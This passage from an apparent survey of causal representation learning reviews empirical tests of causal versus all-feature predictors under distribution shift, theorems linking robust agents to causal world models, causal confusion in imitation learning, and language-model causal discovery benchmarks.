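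Proofs of identifiability assume unlimited data and perfect training. Researchers usually test the resulting methods on synthetic data that fit the methods' assumptions. Gamella, Bing and Runge (2025), in *Sanity Checking Causal Representation Learning on a Simple Real-World System*, instead used a physical device, a tunnel with a colored light at one end, a camera at the other and two rotating polarizing filters between them. The five causal variables are the brightness of the light's red, green and blue components and the angles of the two filters. The researchers set all five, so they knew their true values.

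They tested three methods, giving each the additional information it requires. They also ran each method on noise-free measurements simulated from the same inputs.

The contrastive method received 10,000 images from an ordinary environment and 10,000 more for each of five interventions, one per variable. The average correlation between recovered and true variables was 0.891 on simulated images and 0.285 on real ones. The recovered graph was wrong by an average of 2 arrows for the simulated images and 7.6 for the real ones, although five variables form only ten pairs. Gamella and colleagues suspect that noise is responsible. The method assumes that the causal variables determine the image exactly, but the real lights flicker and the camera's sensor adds noise. Comparing densities, as in the two-pixel example, is also statistically delicate.

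The second method used paired views from different instruments. It recovered the colors from the camera images and light sensors, even though these sensors violated one of the method's assumptions. It failed to recover the filter angles from the images and the angle sensors, although each angle sensor measures its angle almost perfectly. The images do contain information about the angles, since a network with the same architecture could predict them when trained with labels.

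The third method, CITRIS, learns from time sequences and labels showing which variable was intervened on at each step. Its recovered variables explained about 9% of the variance in the matching true variables on real data and 12% on simulated data, so noise can't be the main reason for its failure. Gamella and colleagues left out the original procedure for choosing among trained models because it requires the true variables. This omission may have lowered the scores.

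The researchers stress that only failure is informative in this test, since a method that works in a light tunnel might still fail on X-rays. The test also covers only the mixing function. The researchers themselves generated the causal relations among the five inputs, so the experiment can't show whether structural causal models describe real hidden variables well.

### From recovered variables to predictions

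Suppose a method works perfectly and returns S₁ and S₂. An ordinary regression on these variables makes the same predictions as one on the rotated variables A and B, because each pair is a linear function of the other. If brightness correlates with disease in the training data, both regressions use it. The same thing happened earlier with smoke exposure and cough scores, although both variables were known from the start.

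Separating the variables makes it possible to drop one of them. A doctor who predicts the fluid level can discard S₁ and lose nothing, but discarding B leaves only A, which explains half the variance of S₂. The method returns variables without names, so identifying S₁ as the one to drop requires either a person who inspects them or environments in which the relation between S₁ and the target changes.

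A robust predictor can also do without identified variables, since (A + B)/√2 equals S₂ and is just as stable. Some methods therefore skip identification and search directly for a representation with the right independences. Behnam and Wang (2025), in *Measure-Theoretic Anti-Causal Representation Learning*, do this for images that are effects of the target. Their network, ACIA, first extracts features that reflect both the disease and the hospital. A second stage then removes what differs between hospitals among patients with the same label, so that

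φ(X) ⊥ E | Y

where φ(X) is the final representation and E is the environment. This is the condition that Veitch and colleagues derived for anticausal prediction, with the hospital as the attribute that shouldn't matter. On Camelyon17, a set of tissue slides from several hospitals, ACIA was right 84.4% of the time, compared with 65.5% for the best of the other methods. This is a large gain in accuracy, but it doesn't show that the network found causal variables, because nobody knows the true causal variables behind a tissue slide.

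Even a representation that meets the condition exactly can give wrong probabilities when the disease rate changes, as the detector did in the section on label shift. The hospital still has to estimate the new rate and correct for it.

The anticausal condition is also wrong for causal prediction. In the weather station example, the share of cold stations at high altitude differs between the two countries. Altitude therefore depends on the country given the temperature, and a learner can satisfy the condition only by ignoring altitude, its one useful feature.

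Behnam and Wang (2026), in *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning*, try to choose the condition from the data. They consider three:

φ(X) ⊥ E | Y  if the target causes the features
Y ⊥ E | φ(X)  if features cause the target, and any confounding acts through the features
φ(X) ⊥ E  if a hidden confounder affects the target and, separately, some of the features

The method, SaCRL, measures how badly a representation violates each condition while still predicting well, and gives the most weight to the condition that is easiest to satisfy. For the weather stations, this would be the second condition, because the rule for predicting temperature from altitude is the same in both countries. Behnam and Wang report that SaCRL recovered the true structure in synthetic and partly synthetic data and had the best accuracy on three standard image datasets.

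The guarantee requires training environments that differ in P(X), P(X|Y) and P(Y|X). If the environments were identical, all three conditions would hold for every representation, and the data would give no basis for choosing between them. The formal problem also assumes that a single structure generated the whole dataset, but in the paper's medical example, symptoms, biomarkers and vital signs each follow a different one.

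Causal representation learning also needs diverse data. Schölkopf and colleagues discuss the alternative of training a very large model on as many environments as possible. They grant that this often does better on benchmarks in the short term, but object that nobody can check in advance whether the data are diverse enough. The same objection applies to the identifiability theorems, which may require an intervention on every hidden variable. Data that rich would often help ordinary training too, as in the regression on smoke exposure and cough scores.

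The theorems also assume that the mixing function stays the same, so they don't cover changes of equipment, which are some of the most common shifts in medical imaging. In the two-pixel example, the learner computes the fluid level as (X₁ − X₂)/2. If a new scanner doubles the second pixel, this formula gives (3S₂ − S₁)/2, so a more severe infection now lowers the reading for a given amount of fluid. The learner's causal model of the lungs is still correct, because infection causes fluid exactly as before, but the values it computes for the variables are wrong.

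Andrea Dittadi and colleagues found a similar limit in *On the Transfer of Disentangled Representations in Realistic Settings* (2021), using a million simulated images and more than 1,800 real ones of a robot finger and a cube. Disentangled representations helped a predictor handle cases missing from its own training data, as long as the network that produced the representations had seen such images. When that network had not seen them either, disentanglement helped little.

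## Whether a robust learner must have learned a causal model

Causal representation learning rests on the hope that a causal model will make a predictor robust. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, proved that, conversely, an agent that does nearly as well as possible under a large enough set of shifts must have learned an approximate causal model of its environment, whatever its architecture or training.

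### The setting

The agent observes some variables (possibly none) and makes one decision. Its score depends on that decision and on other variables, some of which it may not observe. Its *regret* is the gap between its average score and the best average score possible in that environment. Prediction is the special case in which the decision is the predicted label and a smaller loss means a higher score.

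Each shift is an intervention that changes a variable regardless of the values of the others, for example by setting it to a constant or swapping its yes and no values. Random mixtures of interventions also count, such as applying one to a random 40% of patients and another to the rest. The agent is told which shift has occurred but can't train in the new environment.

Richens and Everitt assume that the decision doesn't affect the variables that determine its score, so their result doesn't cover most robots. They also assume that no single policy is best under every distribution, since an agent with such a policy wouldn't need to know anything about its environment. If the agent has zero regret under all these distribution shifts, the causal graph and the mechanisms of all the variables that affect the score can be inferred from its choices. The exceptions have measure zero, as in the causal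 hierarchy theorem.

### Recovering the model from the agent's choices

The proof works by finding the points at which the agent's decision changes. Suppose that 20% of people in a town smoke, and that smoking causes a disease that affects 30% of smokers and 5% of nonsmokers. A doctor who sees no records must decide whether to treat the whole town. Treatment earns 4 points for each sick person and loses 1 for each healthy one, so it is worthwhile if more than 20% of people are sick.

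An observer who knows the scores but not the disease rates can infer those rates from the doctor's choices. If someone makes a share q of the people smoke and cures everyone else, the disease rate is 0.3q, and a doctor with zero regret starts treating when q passes 2/3. The observer can then calculate the rate among smokers as 0.2/(2/3) = 30%. If someone instead stops a share q from smoking and gives everyone else the disease, the doctor stops treating when q passes 0.84, which implies a rate of 5% among nonsmokers.

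The two rates differ, so smoking affects the disease. A doctor who believed that the disease makes people smoke would expect a rate of 10% even in a town where everyone had to smoke. This doctor would withhold treatment there and lose 0.5 points per person. The full proof repeats the procedure for each variable, starting with those that affect the score directly and working back to their causes.

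If the agent has some regret, the recovered model is approximate. Suppose the doctor can lose up to 0.05 points per person. The doctor may then choose wrongly whenever the disease rate is between 19% and 21%, so the first switch can come anywhere between q = 0.63 and q = 0.70, and the observer's estimate for smokers could be anywhere from 28.6% to 31.6%. In general, when the regret is small, the error in the recovered probabilities grows in proportion to it. The recovered model can also miss weak effects. If smoking raised the risk only from 10% to 10.5%, a regret of 0.05 points could be enough for the model to omit the arrow from smoking to disease.

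### How much robustness the theorem demands

Low regret is a stricter requirement than low worst-case error. In the earlier example with smoke exposure and a cough score, the causal predictor had a squared error of 1 at the training hospital, where the best possible error was 0.5, so its regret there was 0.5. The predictor is robust in the worst-case sense, but it is not the low-regret agent that the theorem describes.

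The theorem also requires the agent to be robust to interventions on every variable in the environment. A pneumonia detector can work with a new scanner without having learned whether smoking causes pneumonia. Richens and Everitt expect robustness to fewer shifts to still require some causal knowledge, but they don't prove how much.

The theorem also doesn't imply that ordinary training produces such an agent. If the training data and assumptions are compatible with both X → Y and Y → X, no method can guarantee low regret under both covariate shift and label shift. Richens and Everitt stress that training across many environments creates an incentive to learn a causal model but can't supply information missing from the data.

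A finite set of tests can't confirm that an agent meets the theorem's conditions either. *Model Discovery Agent* (2026) describes a system that uses a language model to propose explicit mechanisms and choose experiments. The paper cites the theorem but acknowledges that good predictions on its held-out interventions don't establish that the system has identified the causal structure.

Richens and Everitt thought that restricting the result to decisions that don't affect the environment mainly simplified the proof. *Agents robust to distribution shifts learn causal world models even under mediation*, a later paper listed in *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026), extends the result to decisions that do affect it.

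### New goals instead of new environments

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) studies agents that pursue many goals in one unchanging environment. The agent sees the environment's full state, and each action leads to a new state with a fixed probability. A goal can be a sequence of up to n subgoals. For every such goal, the agent's probability of success must be at least 1 − δ times that of the best possible agent.

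Its choices then reveal the probability P of any transition with an error of at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

In the proof, the agent chooses between two incompatible goals, and its action is used to infer which one is more achievable. With n = 101 and δ = 0.5, the error for a transition with 50% probability is at most 10 percentage points. So even an agent that succeeds only half as often as possible must know a lot about its environment if it can pursue long sequences of goals. But for a transition with 0.1% probability, the bound is about 0.6 points, which is larger than the probability itself, so the agent may know nothing about that transition. Agents that care only about the next step don't need a model at all.

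In an experiment with 20 states and five actions, the trained agents failed completely at some goals, which violated the theorem's assumption. Richens and colleagues still recovered accurate transition probabilities on average, and the error shrank as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

Such a model doesn't have to be fully causal. Suppose a robot can press a button that turns on a lamp and a fan at the same moment. The robot can achieve any goal involving them without knowing whether the lamp's circuit powers the fan. It needs to know this only if someone might cut the lamp's wire, which is a change of environment. Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to new environments requires strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals. They note that their theorem establishes what information the policy contains, not whether the agent uses it to plan.

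### Braking because the brake light is on

In *behavioral cloning*, a network learns to act by predicting an expert's action from what the expert saw. This can fail in a way that held-out data don't reveal. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the classic example. A network learns to drive from images that include the dashboard, where a light comes on when the driver brakes, and it learns to brake when the light is on. A network trained without the dashboard in view has less information but drives better, because it has to brake in response to pedestrians instead.

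Suppose a recording has 1,000 frames, and the driver brakes for 50 frames in a row. The light shows whether the driver was braking in the previous frame. The rule "brake if the light is on" is wrong only in the first frame of braking and the first frame after it, so it is right 99.8% of the time. But when the network drives the car by this rule, its own actions change the distribution of its inputs. The light never comes on, so the car never starts to brake.

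De Haan and colleagues reproduced the problem in simple control tasks and Atari games by adding the previous action to the inputs. Networks given the previous action needed many more demonstrations to do as well as networks without it, or never did. In Pong, they predicted the expert's moves on held-out data better but scored worse when they played.

De Haan and colleagues also cite other researchers' results from a realistic driving game. A network that saw the car's past positions had a better validation score than one that didn't (0.83 against 0.99, where lower is better), but it drove only about half as far and needed 2.9 interventions instead of 1.3. It also had more collisions, though the counts varied so much that the difference could be noise.

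"Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning" trains one network that can work with any subset of the inputs. It then finds the right subset by letting the network act and measuring its reward, or by asking the expert what to do in situations where different subsets lead to different actions. A few trials are often enough, because using the wrong inputs can cause obvious mistakes, such as driving without regard for pedestrians.

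Researchers disagree about the diagnosis. Guo, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation*, mention earlier work that attributes the problem to covariate shift caused by feedback, not causal confusion. They describe the problem as unsolved under either name and add a case from robotics. A small network learns to correct a large robot model from moments when a person takes over. Its target is the person's action minus the robot's intended action. If the network receives the intended action as an input, it can cancel that action exactly, and then has to learn the whole task from a few corrections. Guo and colleagues prove that learning the correction is then equivalent to learning the whole task for any amount of data, though this would do no harm with enough data. They removed the intended action from the inputs. With two hours of human data, their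 system raised a robot's success rate at inserting a plug into a socket from 10% to 53%.

### Can more data remove the confusion?

In the brake-light example, the bad rule fails in two frames, so the recording contains evidence against it. In *Scaling Behavior Cloning Improves Causal Reasoning*, Yue, Salia and colleagues (2026) trained small networks on a similar problem, in which the expert brakes exactly when there is an obstacle. Networks with more layers learned faster to respond to the obstacle rather than the light. A linear network made no progress, although it could have represented the right rule.

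They then trained models with up to 1.2 billion parameters on thousands of hours of people playing video games. To measure how much a model relied on the screen rather than the player's previous actions, they replaced some frames with others from the same game and recorded how much its predictions changed. Larger models and more data increased this reliance, except with the smallest dataset. But the measure can't show whether a model relies on the right part of the screen.

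Language models also learn by imitation, since they predict text that people wrote. Some AI safety researchers argue that *passive* training, on a fixed dataset, could leave them causally confused however large the dataset is. The argument starts with hidden confounders. In the two towns where dust at work caused both a cough and a disease, 24% of people with a cough had the disease in the first town and 35% in the second. If the towns are equally large, a model trained on the pooled records learns 31%, which is wrong in both. More records from the same towns would only make the estimate of 31% more precise.

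The next step in the argument is that people use these models to act, or to advise others who act. A comment on *Why I think scaling laws will continue to drive progress* likewise argues that good decisions require P(X | do(A)), but a fixed dataset gives only ordinary conditional probabilities.

One reply is that the model is stuck at 31% only if nothing in the records reveals the town or the patient's job. Text is full of such clues, and a large network can use them to infer a variable that nobody recorded explicitly. Richens and Everitt cite a network that was trained only to predict legal moves in the board game Othello and developed an internal representation of the board. When researchers edited that representation, the predicted moves changed to match. But the earlier moves in Othello determine the board completely, so there was no hidden confounder.

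Text also describes interventions. A model that learns to predict the results sections of medical papers is learning from randomized trials, even though it never ran one. The limits of purely observational data therefore don't apply in the same way, but what the model can learn still depends on which experiments people have done and reported.

Developers can also fine-tune a model through interaction, so that its training data include the effects of its own actions. De Haan and colleagues proposed a similar solution. Skeptics argue that fine-tuning on another fixed dataset may just replace old spurious correlations with new ones. Experiments have yet to settle how much interaction is enough.

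### Learning how to experiment

A passive learner might not need to know the causal structure of each new environment in advance if it has learned how to discover it. *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* (2023) tested this idea with agents that learned by imitating an expert who first experimented and then used the results to reach a goal. When the agents later acted for themselves, they could apply this strategy to causal relations that were absent from their training data.

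These results come from simplified environments in which the demonstrations included experiments and the agents could interact at test time. Explanations in words were particularly helpful in the harder settings. The paper does not claim that passive learning is as good as active learning, and it predicts that models fine-tuned through interaction will develop more robust strategies.

Researchers have recently tested whether language models can experiment well without familiar facts to rely on. *CausaLab* (2026) describes the worry that models are "causal parrots", which repeat causal claims from their training text but cannot discover new ones. To get around this, *Causal Discovery Bench* (2026) gives agents a simulated system whose variables carry no clues about their meaning. The agents choose experiments on a limited budget and must work out what causes what. Of the errors that could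 be attributed, 94.4% in linear systems and 84.5% in nonlinear ones came from the design of the experiments, not from later inference. But in many episodes, agents collected enough data to identify the causal parents and then failed to build an estimator from it, which suggests that analysis was a problem too.

*Active Causal Discovery Benchmark* (Deb, Shah and Krishnan, 2026) compared language models with the PC algorithm, extended with a simple rule for choosing interventions. The table gives the F1 scores.

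| Method | F1 for directed arrows |
|---|---|
| PC with chosen interventions | 42.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 31.7% |
| Random graph | 23.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 22.9% |

The language models tended to infer too many arrows, while PC inferred too few. Giving the models statistical tools often led them to abstain rather than choose more useful interventions. Deb and colleagues treat these results as a check of the benchmark, whose graphs have so many arrows that random guessing scores well. Both companies have since released stronger models.

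Training can improve at least part of this ability. In *CauSim*, Astorga, Kriz and van der Schaar (2026) had language models write structural causal models as computer programs, which can calculate the correct answer to any interventional or counterfactual question. Training on these answers improved causal reasoning about unseen medical cases, even when the programs used only nonsense variables. But each question came with a full description of the mechanisms, so the models practiced working out the consequences of a known causal model, not discovering an unknown one.

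## Tests of causal features against all features on real data

An agent that must do nearly as well as possible under every shift needs a causal model, but most predictors face only a few particular shifts, such as a move to another state, and experiments are needed to tell whether knowing the causes helps in those cases. Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, compared models that used only causes of the target with models that used every available feature. On all 16 tasks, the models with every feature did at least as well, up to error bars, in both familiar and new environments.

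### Sorting causes from effects

The tasks use tabular data on health, employment, education, social benefits and politics, and each task has a natural split into training and test environments. For example, one task is to predict who votes in US presidential elections, with training data from outside the South and test data from the South.

Nastl and Hardt sorted the features using published research, government sources and advice from a medical practitioner. They called a feature *causal* only if it almost certainly affects the target and it is hard to argue that the target affects it. The larger set of *arguably causal* features also includes those that plausibly affect the target, even if the target may affect them too. *Anticausal* features are almost certainly effects of the target.

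In the diabetes task, models learn from white Americans and then predict which other Americans have a diagnosis. The survey provides 25 features:

| Group | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Causal | 4 | Education, past smoking, sex, marital status |
| Added in the arguably causal set | 13 | Weight, diet, exercise, alcohol, income |
| Anticausal | 6 | High blood pressure, high cholesterol, past stroke, health insurance |
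| Other | 2 | State, year |

Obesity raises the risk of diabetes, but insulin therapy can also add weight, so weight is only arguably causal. Insurance counts as an effect because the expense of treatment gives people with diabetes a reason to get coverage. The risk of diabetes also rises with age, which isn't among the 25 features, so even a perfect sorting of the features would miss a major cause.

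For each task and set of features, Nastl and Hardt trained 12 to 23 kinds of model, including boosted decision trees, neural networks and methods designed for distribution shift. They tried 50 settings of each kind, training about 42,000 models in the main runs.

### All features against causes

Neither the causal nor the arguably causal features significantly outperformed the full set on any task. The arguably causal features always did at least as well as the causal ones, within error bars.

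In 7 of the 16 tasks, the models with only causal features did little more than predict the most common label for everyone. In the task of predicting deaths in intensive care, for example, only five of the 7,491 features counted as causal (age, sex, ethnicity, height and weight), and these are of little help in predicting which patients will die. Such failures show that the most certain causes can be weak predictors, but not whether their relation to the target is stable.

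Nastl and Hardt therefore also compared the *shift gap*, the difference in accuracy between familiar and new environments. If causal relations are more stable, causal models should have smaller gaps. The full set had a significantly smaller gap than the causal set in seven tasks. The causal set had a smaller gap only for deaths in intensive care, where its model predicted the majority label for every patient. The gap is a poor measure of stability for a constant prediction, whose accuracy depends only on how common each label is. In the poverty task, the accuracy of a constant prediction differs by 21.6 percentage points between environments.

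Five tasks had anticausal features. Models that used only these features did no better than a constant prediction in familiar environments, and in two tasks they did extremely badly in new ones. Yet adding the anticausal features to the causal or arguably causal ones improved accuracy in new environments in all five tasks, which Nastl and Hardt call astounding.

It is less surprising given that a feature affects accuracy only if it changes predictions. Suppose that 10% of people have diabetes, that high blood pressure is three times as common among them as among others, and that obesity is four times as common. High blood pressure alone raises the probability of diabetes to 25%, and obesity alone to 31%, so the prediction stays "healthy" in both cases. If the two are independent given the diagnosis, together they raise the probability to 57%, and the prediction changes to "diabetic".

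Methods that look for causal structure didn't help either. On the eight tasks with enough training environments, Nastl and Hardt tested five causal training methods, including invariant risk minimization. None did better than ordinary models trained on the arguably causal features. The PC algorithm found causal parents of the target in only 4 of 14 tasks. For diabetes, the only parent it found was high blood pressure, which Nastl and Hardt had classified as an effect. Another discovery algorithm, which they ran on 1,000 examples to save memory, identified being born in South Dakota as the only cause of unemployment.

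They trained another 460,000 models, mainly to check whether mistakes in sorting the features could explain the results. They removed or added single features and tried 500 random subsets of the features in each of 14 tasks. Only one task, ASSISTments, had subsets that significantly beat the full set.

The ASSISTments models predict whether a student will solve a problem in an online learning tool on the first attempt. They are trained on data from about 700 schools and tested on 10 others. Every random subset of features that beat the full set left out the skill that a problem tests, such as rounding. That skill clearly affects whether the student gets the answer right, so in the one exception, dropping a cause helped. Nastl and Hardt do not explain this, but they found that the mix of skills differs a lot between the training and test schools. The models may have seen too few examples of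 the skills that students at the test schools practice. Or a skill's difficulty may depend on what each school has recently taught, which the data does not include.

### Does the best classifier stay the best?

Nastl and Hardt offer a simple explanation for their results. They observe that if every environment is a *positive reweighting* of the others, with the same kinds of cases in different, nonzero proportions, then the classifier with the lowest possible error in one environment has the lowest possible error in all of them. Standard methods often get close to this classifier on tabular data with few features, so it would be sensible to train the best possible model on everything.

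The observation is correct if the weights depend only on the features. This is covariate shift, and P(Y|X) doesn't change. A subset of the causes can then even be less stable than the full set, just as altitude alone predicts temperature less reliably than altitude and latitude together.

If the weights also depend on the label, the observation is false in general. The new odds of disease are

P\*(1|x)/P\*(0|x) = P(1|x)/P(0|x) × w(x,1)/w(x,0)

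and the best prediction changes for every x whose odds cross 1. Label shift is a counterexample. In the earlier detector example, the weights were 0.2 for sick patients and 1.8 for healthy ones, both positive, yet the best prediction for a patient with a score of 0.80 changed from sick to healthy.

Even so, the explanation can be nearly right if the features almost determine the label. With these weights, the best prediction changes only for patients whose original probability was between 50% and 90%. Informative features, whether they are causes of the label, effects of it or neither, move many patients out of that range. Using more features can therefore make a classifier's decisions less sensitive to label shift, though its probabilities still need correcting. It is unclear how much of the evidence this explains. Label frequencies hardly changed between environments in the unemployment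 task but changed a lot in the public health insurance task.

### Causes that shift and other features that don't

Machlanski and colleagues object that many of the supposedly causal features don't behave as causal theory requires. They looked at three tasks in which the full feature set had the largest advantage, using Nastl and Hardt's own measurements of concept shift for each feature. In the income task, place of birth and race count as causal, but their relation to income shifted a lot between regions. In the public health insurance task, the same was true of age and of difficulties with vision and thinking. Many features outside the causal sets had hardly shifted at all, which helps explain why models did better with them.

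Machlanski and colleagues conclude that the sorting was wrong or that hidden confounders interfered. In their view, the study shows that the assumptions behind causal generalization failed in these data, not that causal predictors generalize badly when the assumptions hold. Nastl and Hardt largely agree and say that their findings don't contradict the theory. But if the assumptions usually fail, that matters a great deal to someone choosing features for a real task.

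A large shift in a single feature is weak evidence that the feature isn't a cause. Altitude affects temperature, for example, but the relation between them differs between the Alps and Ecuador. Causal theory guarantees stability only when we condition on all the causes together. The measure of concept shift is also hard to interpret, since its values for whole tasks range from 0.01 to 47 billion.

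Machlanski and colleagues also ran a simulation to show when causal features do win:

Y := aX + s(b·R) + noise

X is the causal feature, R is a list of features labeled non-causal, and s is 1 in training. The model with all features did better when s was also 1 in the test data, but the model with X alone did better when s was −1.

How far does s have to fall? If the features are independent with variance 1, the noise has variance 1 and the squares of the numbers in b add up to 1, the expected squared errors are

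1 + (1 − s)²  with all features
1 + s²  with X alone

so X alone wins only when s is below 0.5. The association has to lose more than half its strength. But R appears in the equation for Y, so if we read the equation as a structural causal model, R is a cause whose effect changes. The simulation shows that unstable features are harmful, whether or not they are causes.

Nastl and Hardt also ran simulations in which they shifted the target, the features or the confounders by varying amounts. Using all features gave the best accuracy in new environments unless the shift was strong and acted only on effects of the target.

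### Stand-ins for hidden confounders

Reddy and colleagues attribute the usefulness of non-causal features to hidden confounders whose distribution differs between environments. When there is such a confounder, a feature that is neither a cause nor an effect of the target can help predict it because the feature carries information about the confounder.

The earlier example of dust as a hidden confounder shows how this works. Among people with a cough, 24% had the disease in the first town and 35% in the second. Suppose that the records also say who owns safety boots, which 90% of dust-exposed workers and 10% of other people do. Boots have no effect on the lungs. But among people with both a cough and boots, the disease rate is 37% in the first town and 39% in the second, so the relation is much more stable. (Among those with a cough and no boots, it is 13% and 21%, because boots are an imperfect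 sign of dust.)

Some features that helped prediction in Nastl and Hardt's study look like stand-ins of this kind. Insurance through an employer helped predict income, probably because it indicates what sort of employer someone has. The name of the hospital helped predict sepsis, because different hospitals serve patients with different risks.

The theory of Reddy and colleagues uses mutual information, written I(A;B), which measures in bits how much knowing A reveals about B. For the target Y, the prediction Ŷ, the features X and the environment E, they show that

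I(Y;Ŷ) = I(X;Y|E) − I(X;Y|Ŷ) + ½[I(X;E) − I(X;E|Y) + I(Y;E) − I(Y;E|X)]

The first term is the information the features give about the target within an environment, and the second is the information the prediction does not use. The terms in brackets measure how the features and the target differ between environments. Reddy and colleagues argue that the bracket is zero if a hidden confounder affects both X and Y and either X causes Y or Y causes X. A model should then learn how X relates to Y in each environment, instead of looking for one relation that holds in all of them.

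The step that removes the bracket isn't valid in general. Suppose everyone in one town works in dust, has the disease and coughs, while none of this is true of anyone in another town of the same size. Within either town, coughing gives no information about the disease because everyone is alike, and the formula without the bracket gives zero. But in the pooled records, coughing identifies the sick perfectly and gives one bit of information. The argument for stand-ins doesn't need this step.

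To look for hidden confounding in real data, Reddy and colleagues estimated four kinds of shift in eight of the same tasks, and found all four in every task. However, the estimates of concept shift, I(Y;E|X), can't be right. They lie between 1.88 and 2.13 in seven tasks, while a yes-or-no target never contains more than one bit of information. The four quantities also have to satisfy

I(X;E) + I(Y;E|X) = I(Y;E) + I(X;E|Y)

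For diabetes, the other three estimates imply a concept shift of 0.06, not 2.13. Even correct estimates wouldn't establish hidden confounding, because several mechanisms changing at once could produce the same pattern. Reddy and colleagues also asked the language model GPT-4o to suggest confounders. Its answer for food stamps was state economic policies, which is plausible but isn't evidence about the data.

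Their comparison of feature sets is more informative. The table gives average percent accuracy in new environments for models with randomly chosen settings. Group DRO minimizes the error in the worst training environment, and V-REx penalizes differences in error between training environments.

| Method | Causal | Arguably causal | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees (XGBoost) | 69.9 | 76.7 | 77.0 |
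| Neural network | 69.7 | 73.8 | 73.3 |
| Group DRO | 69.6 | 73.5 | 72.3 |
| Invariant risk minimization | 61.2 | 63.0 | 64.9 |
| V-REx | 56.6 | 63.5 | 63.1 |

With boosted trees, the best method, the full set scored 7.1 points higher than the causal set, and the arguably causal features accounted for 6.8 of those points. With three of the five methods, the arguably causal set did slightly better than the full set. The evidence against using a short list of certain causes is therefore much stronger than the evidence against using every plausible cause. However, the arguably causal set isn't purely causal, because it includes features such as weight that the target may also affect.

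Reddy and colleagues then simulated data with a known hidden confounder and added features that the confounder affects, as proxies for it. The model's error fell as they added more proxies.

### Intensive care and constructed features

Direct comparisons are rare in medicine. *Scoping review of methodology for aiding generalisability and transportability* (Ploddi, Sperrin and colleagues, 2024) searched for methods of building clinical prediction models that work in new populations. Of the 1,761 articles found, 18 qualified. Some of the methods relied on causal knowledge and others on data alone, and the review recommended comparing them on simulated and real datasets.

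In *Causally-informed Deep Learning towards Explainable and Generalizable Outcomes Prediction in Critical Care*, Cheng, Song and colleagues (2025) trained networks on hospital patients aged 75 or younger to predict six outcomes, including death, sepsis and kidney injury, then tested them on older patients. Their method, cDEEP, learns which inputs directly affect each outcome and uses only those, which were between 17 and 27 of the 39 inputs. In most cases it matched or beat invariant risk minimization and three other methods that used all 39. But cDEEP did even better on the older patients when it was fine-tuned on all the inputs. The results were similar when they trained on patients admitted before 2014 and tested on later ones.

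So causal selection can remove many inputs without making predictions much worse, but it didn't give the best predictions. It's also doubtful that the selected inputs are causes. The method keeps an input if it helps predict the later outcome, and for kidney injury it kept creatinine, a substance in the blood that doctors use to diagnose it.

Nastl and Hardt point to a case that may favor causal modeling. Nestor and colleagues trained models on intensive-care records from 2001 and 2002 and tested them on later years. When the hospital changed its record system in 2008, models that used the raw entries performed much worse. Models that used clinical concepts defined by experts, which group different measurements of the same bodily quantity, continued to perform well. But those models kept the effects of the target. Grouping the entries mainly protected them from a change in how the hospital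 recorded its measurements, like the nurses' checklist.

Causal information can also guide a search without excluding any features, as in *CAFE* (Malarkkan, Ying and colleagues, 2026). This system constructs new features by combining old ones, for example by dividing one by another. It first learns a causal graph and sorts the original features into direct causes, indirect causes and others. During the search, it receives a bonus for using likely causes.

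CAFE had the best score on 14 of 15 datasets in tests without a deliberate shift. Grouping features by correlation instead of by the causal graph lowered its score by 8% on a white wine dataset and by 3% on a Boston housing dataset. When the researchers artificially disturbed the inputs, CAFE's performance fell about a quarter to a third as much as that of the strongest competitors. In three tests on US census data where the state or the year changed, CAFE kept 91.4% to 95.2% of its performance. A similar system without causal guidance did worse than the raw features in two of these tests.

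These results support using causal structure as a hint, which is compatible with Nastl and Hardt's finding that it works badly as a filter. But it's hard to tell how much of the benefit comes from causation. CAFE learns its graph with NOTEARS, which did much worse in Reisach and colleagues' simulations once they rescaled the variables. Malarkkan and colleagues don't put all the original features on a common scale, so CAFE's groups may partly reflect the units of measurement.

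### Choosing with a few labels

With a few labeled examples from the new environment, a learner can compare candidate sets of features rather than choosing one in advance. Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues (2026) studied this for linear regression in *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?* Suppose we want to predict skin cancer in a population with a different range of skin tones. One symptom looks different on darker skin, so its relation to the disease has changed. A second symptom's relation to the disease may or may not have changed. The candidate sets are then the causes alone and the causes plus the second symptom. The larger set will usually predict better if the second symptom's relation to the disease is stable, but we can't tell from the graph whether it is.

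Kostin and colleagues prove that if the candidates' expected squared errors in the new environment differ by Δ, a carefully designed method needs on the order of 1/Δ labeled examples to benefit from the better candidate, while simple cross-validation may need on the order of 1/Δ². For Δ = 0.01, that is roughly 100 examples compared with 10,000, ignoring constants. The result requires plenty of training data and a limited change in P(X).

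When the candidates' expected errors differ by Δ, no method can reliably match the better one with far fewer than 1/Δ labels, but choosing the worse one adds only Δ to the expected error. Large shifts tend to increase this difference, so partial causal knowledge is most useful when the new environment is very different. Butler and colleagues likewise argue that basic knowledge of the graph can help even though real causal graphs are often incomplete or wrong.

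## Whether benchmarks contain the shifts that causal theory warns about

Causal theory suggests that when many models are trained on the same data, some of those that do best on familiar data should do badly in new environments, because they rely most on correlations that don't hold there. Researchers who compared large collections of models mostly found that the best models on familiar data also did well in new environments. Either such correlations rarely do much harm in practice, or the tests rarely include the shifts that would expose them.

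### Accuracy on the line

Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, trained more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbor classifiers to vision transformers. They plotted each model's accuracy on held-out data from the training distribution against its accuracy on data from a different distribution. They first applied the probit transform, which turns an accuracy of 84% into 1 and 97.7% into 2. A straight line explained 98% of the variation in accuracy on satellite images taken in later years, and more than 99% on remakes of two standard photo collections. Models still lost accuracy on the new data, but the loss was predictable. Changing the training time or the amount of training data moved models along the same line.

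They also give a simple theory. Two classes form round clouds of points with centers at μ and −μ and standard deviation σ. The shift multiplies μ by α and σ by γ, then moves the two centers a distance β in opposite directions, Δ and −Δ. For a linear classifier with weights θ,

probit(new accuracy) = (α/γ) × probit(old accuracy) + β cos(θ, Δ)/(γσ)

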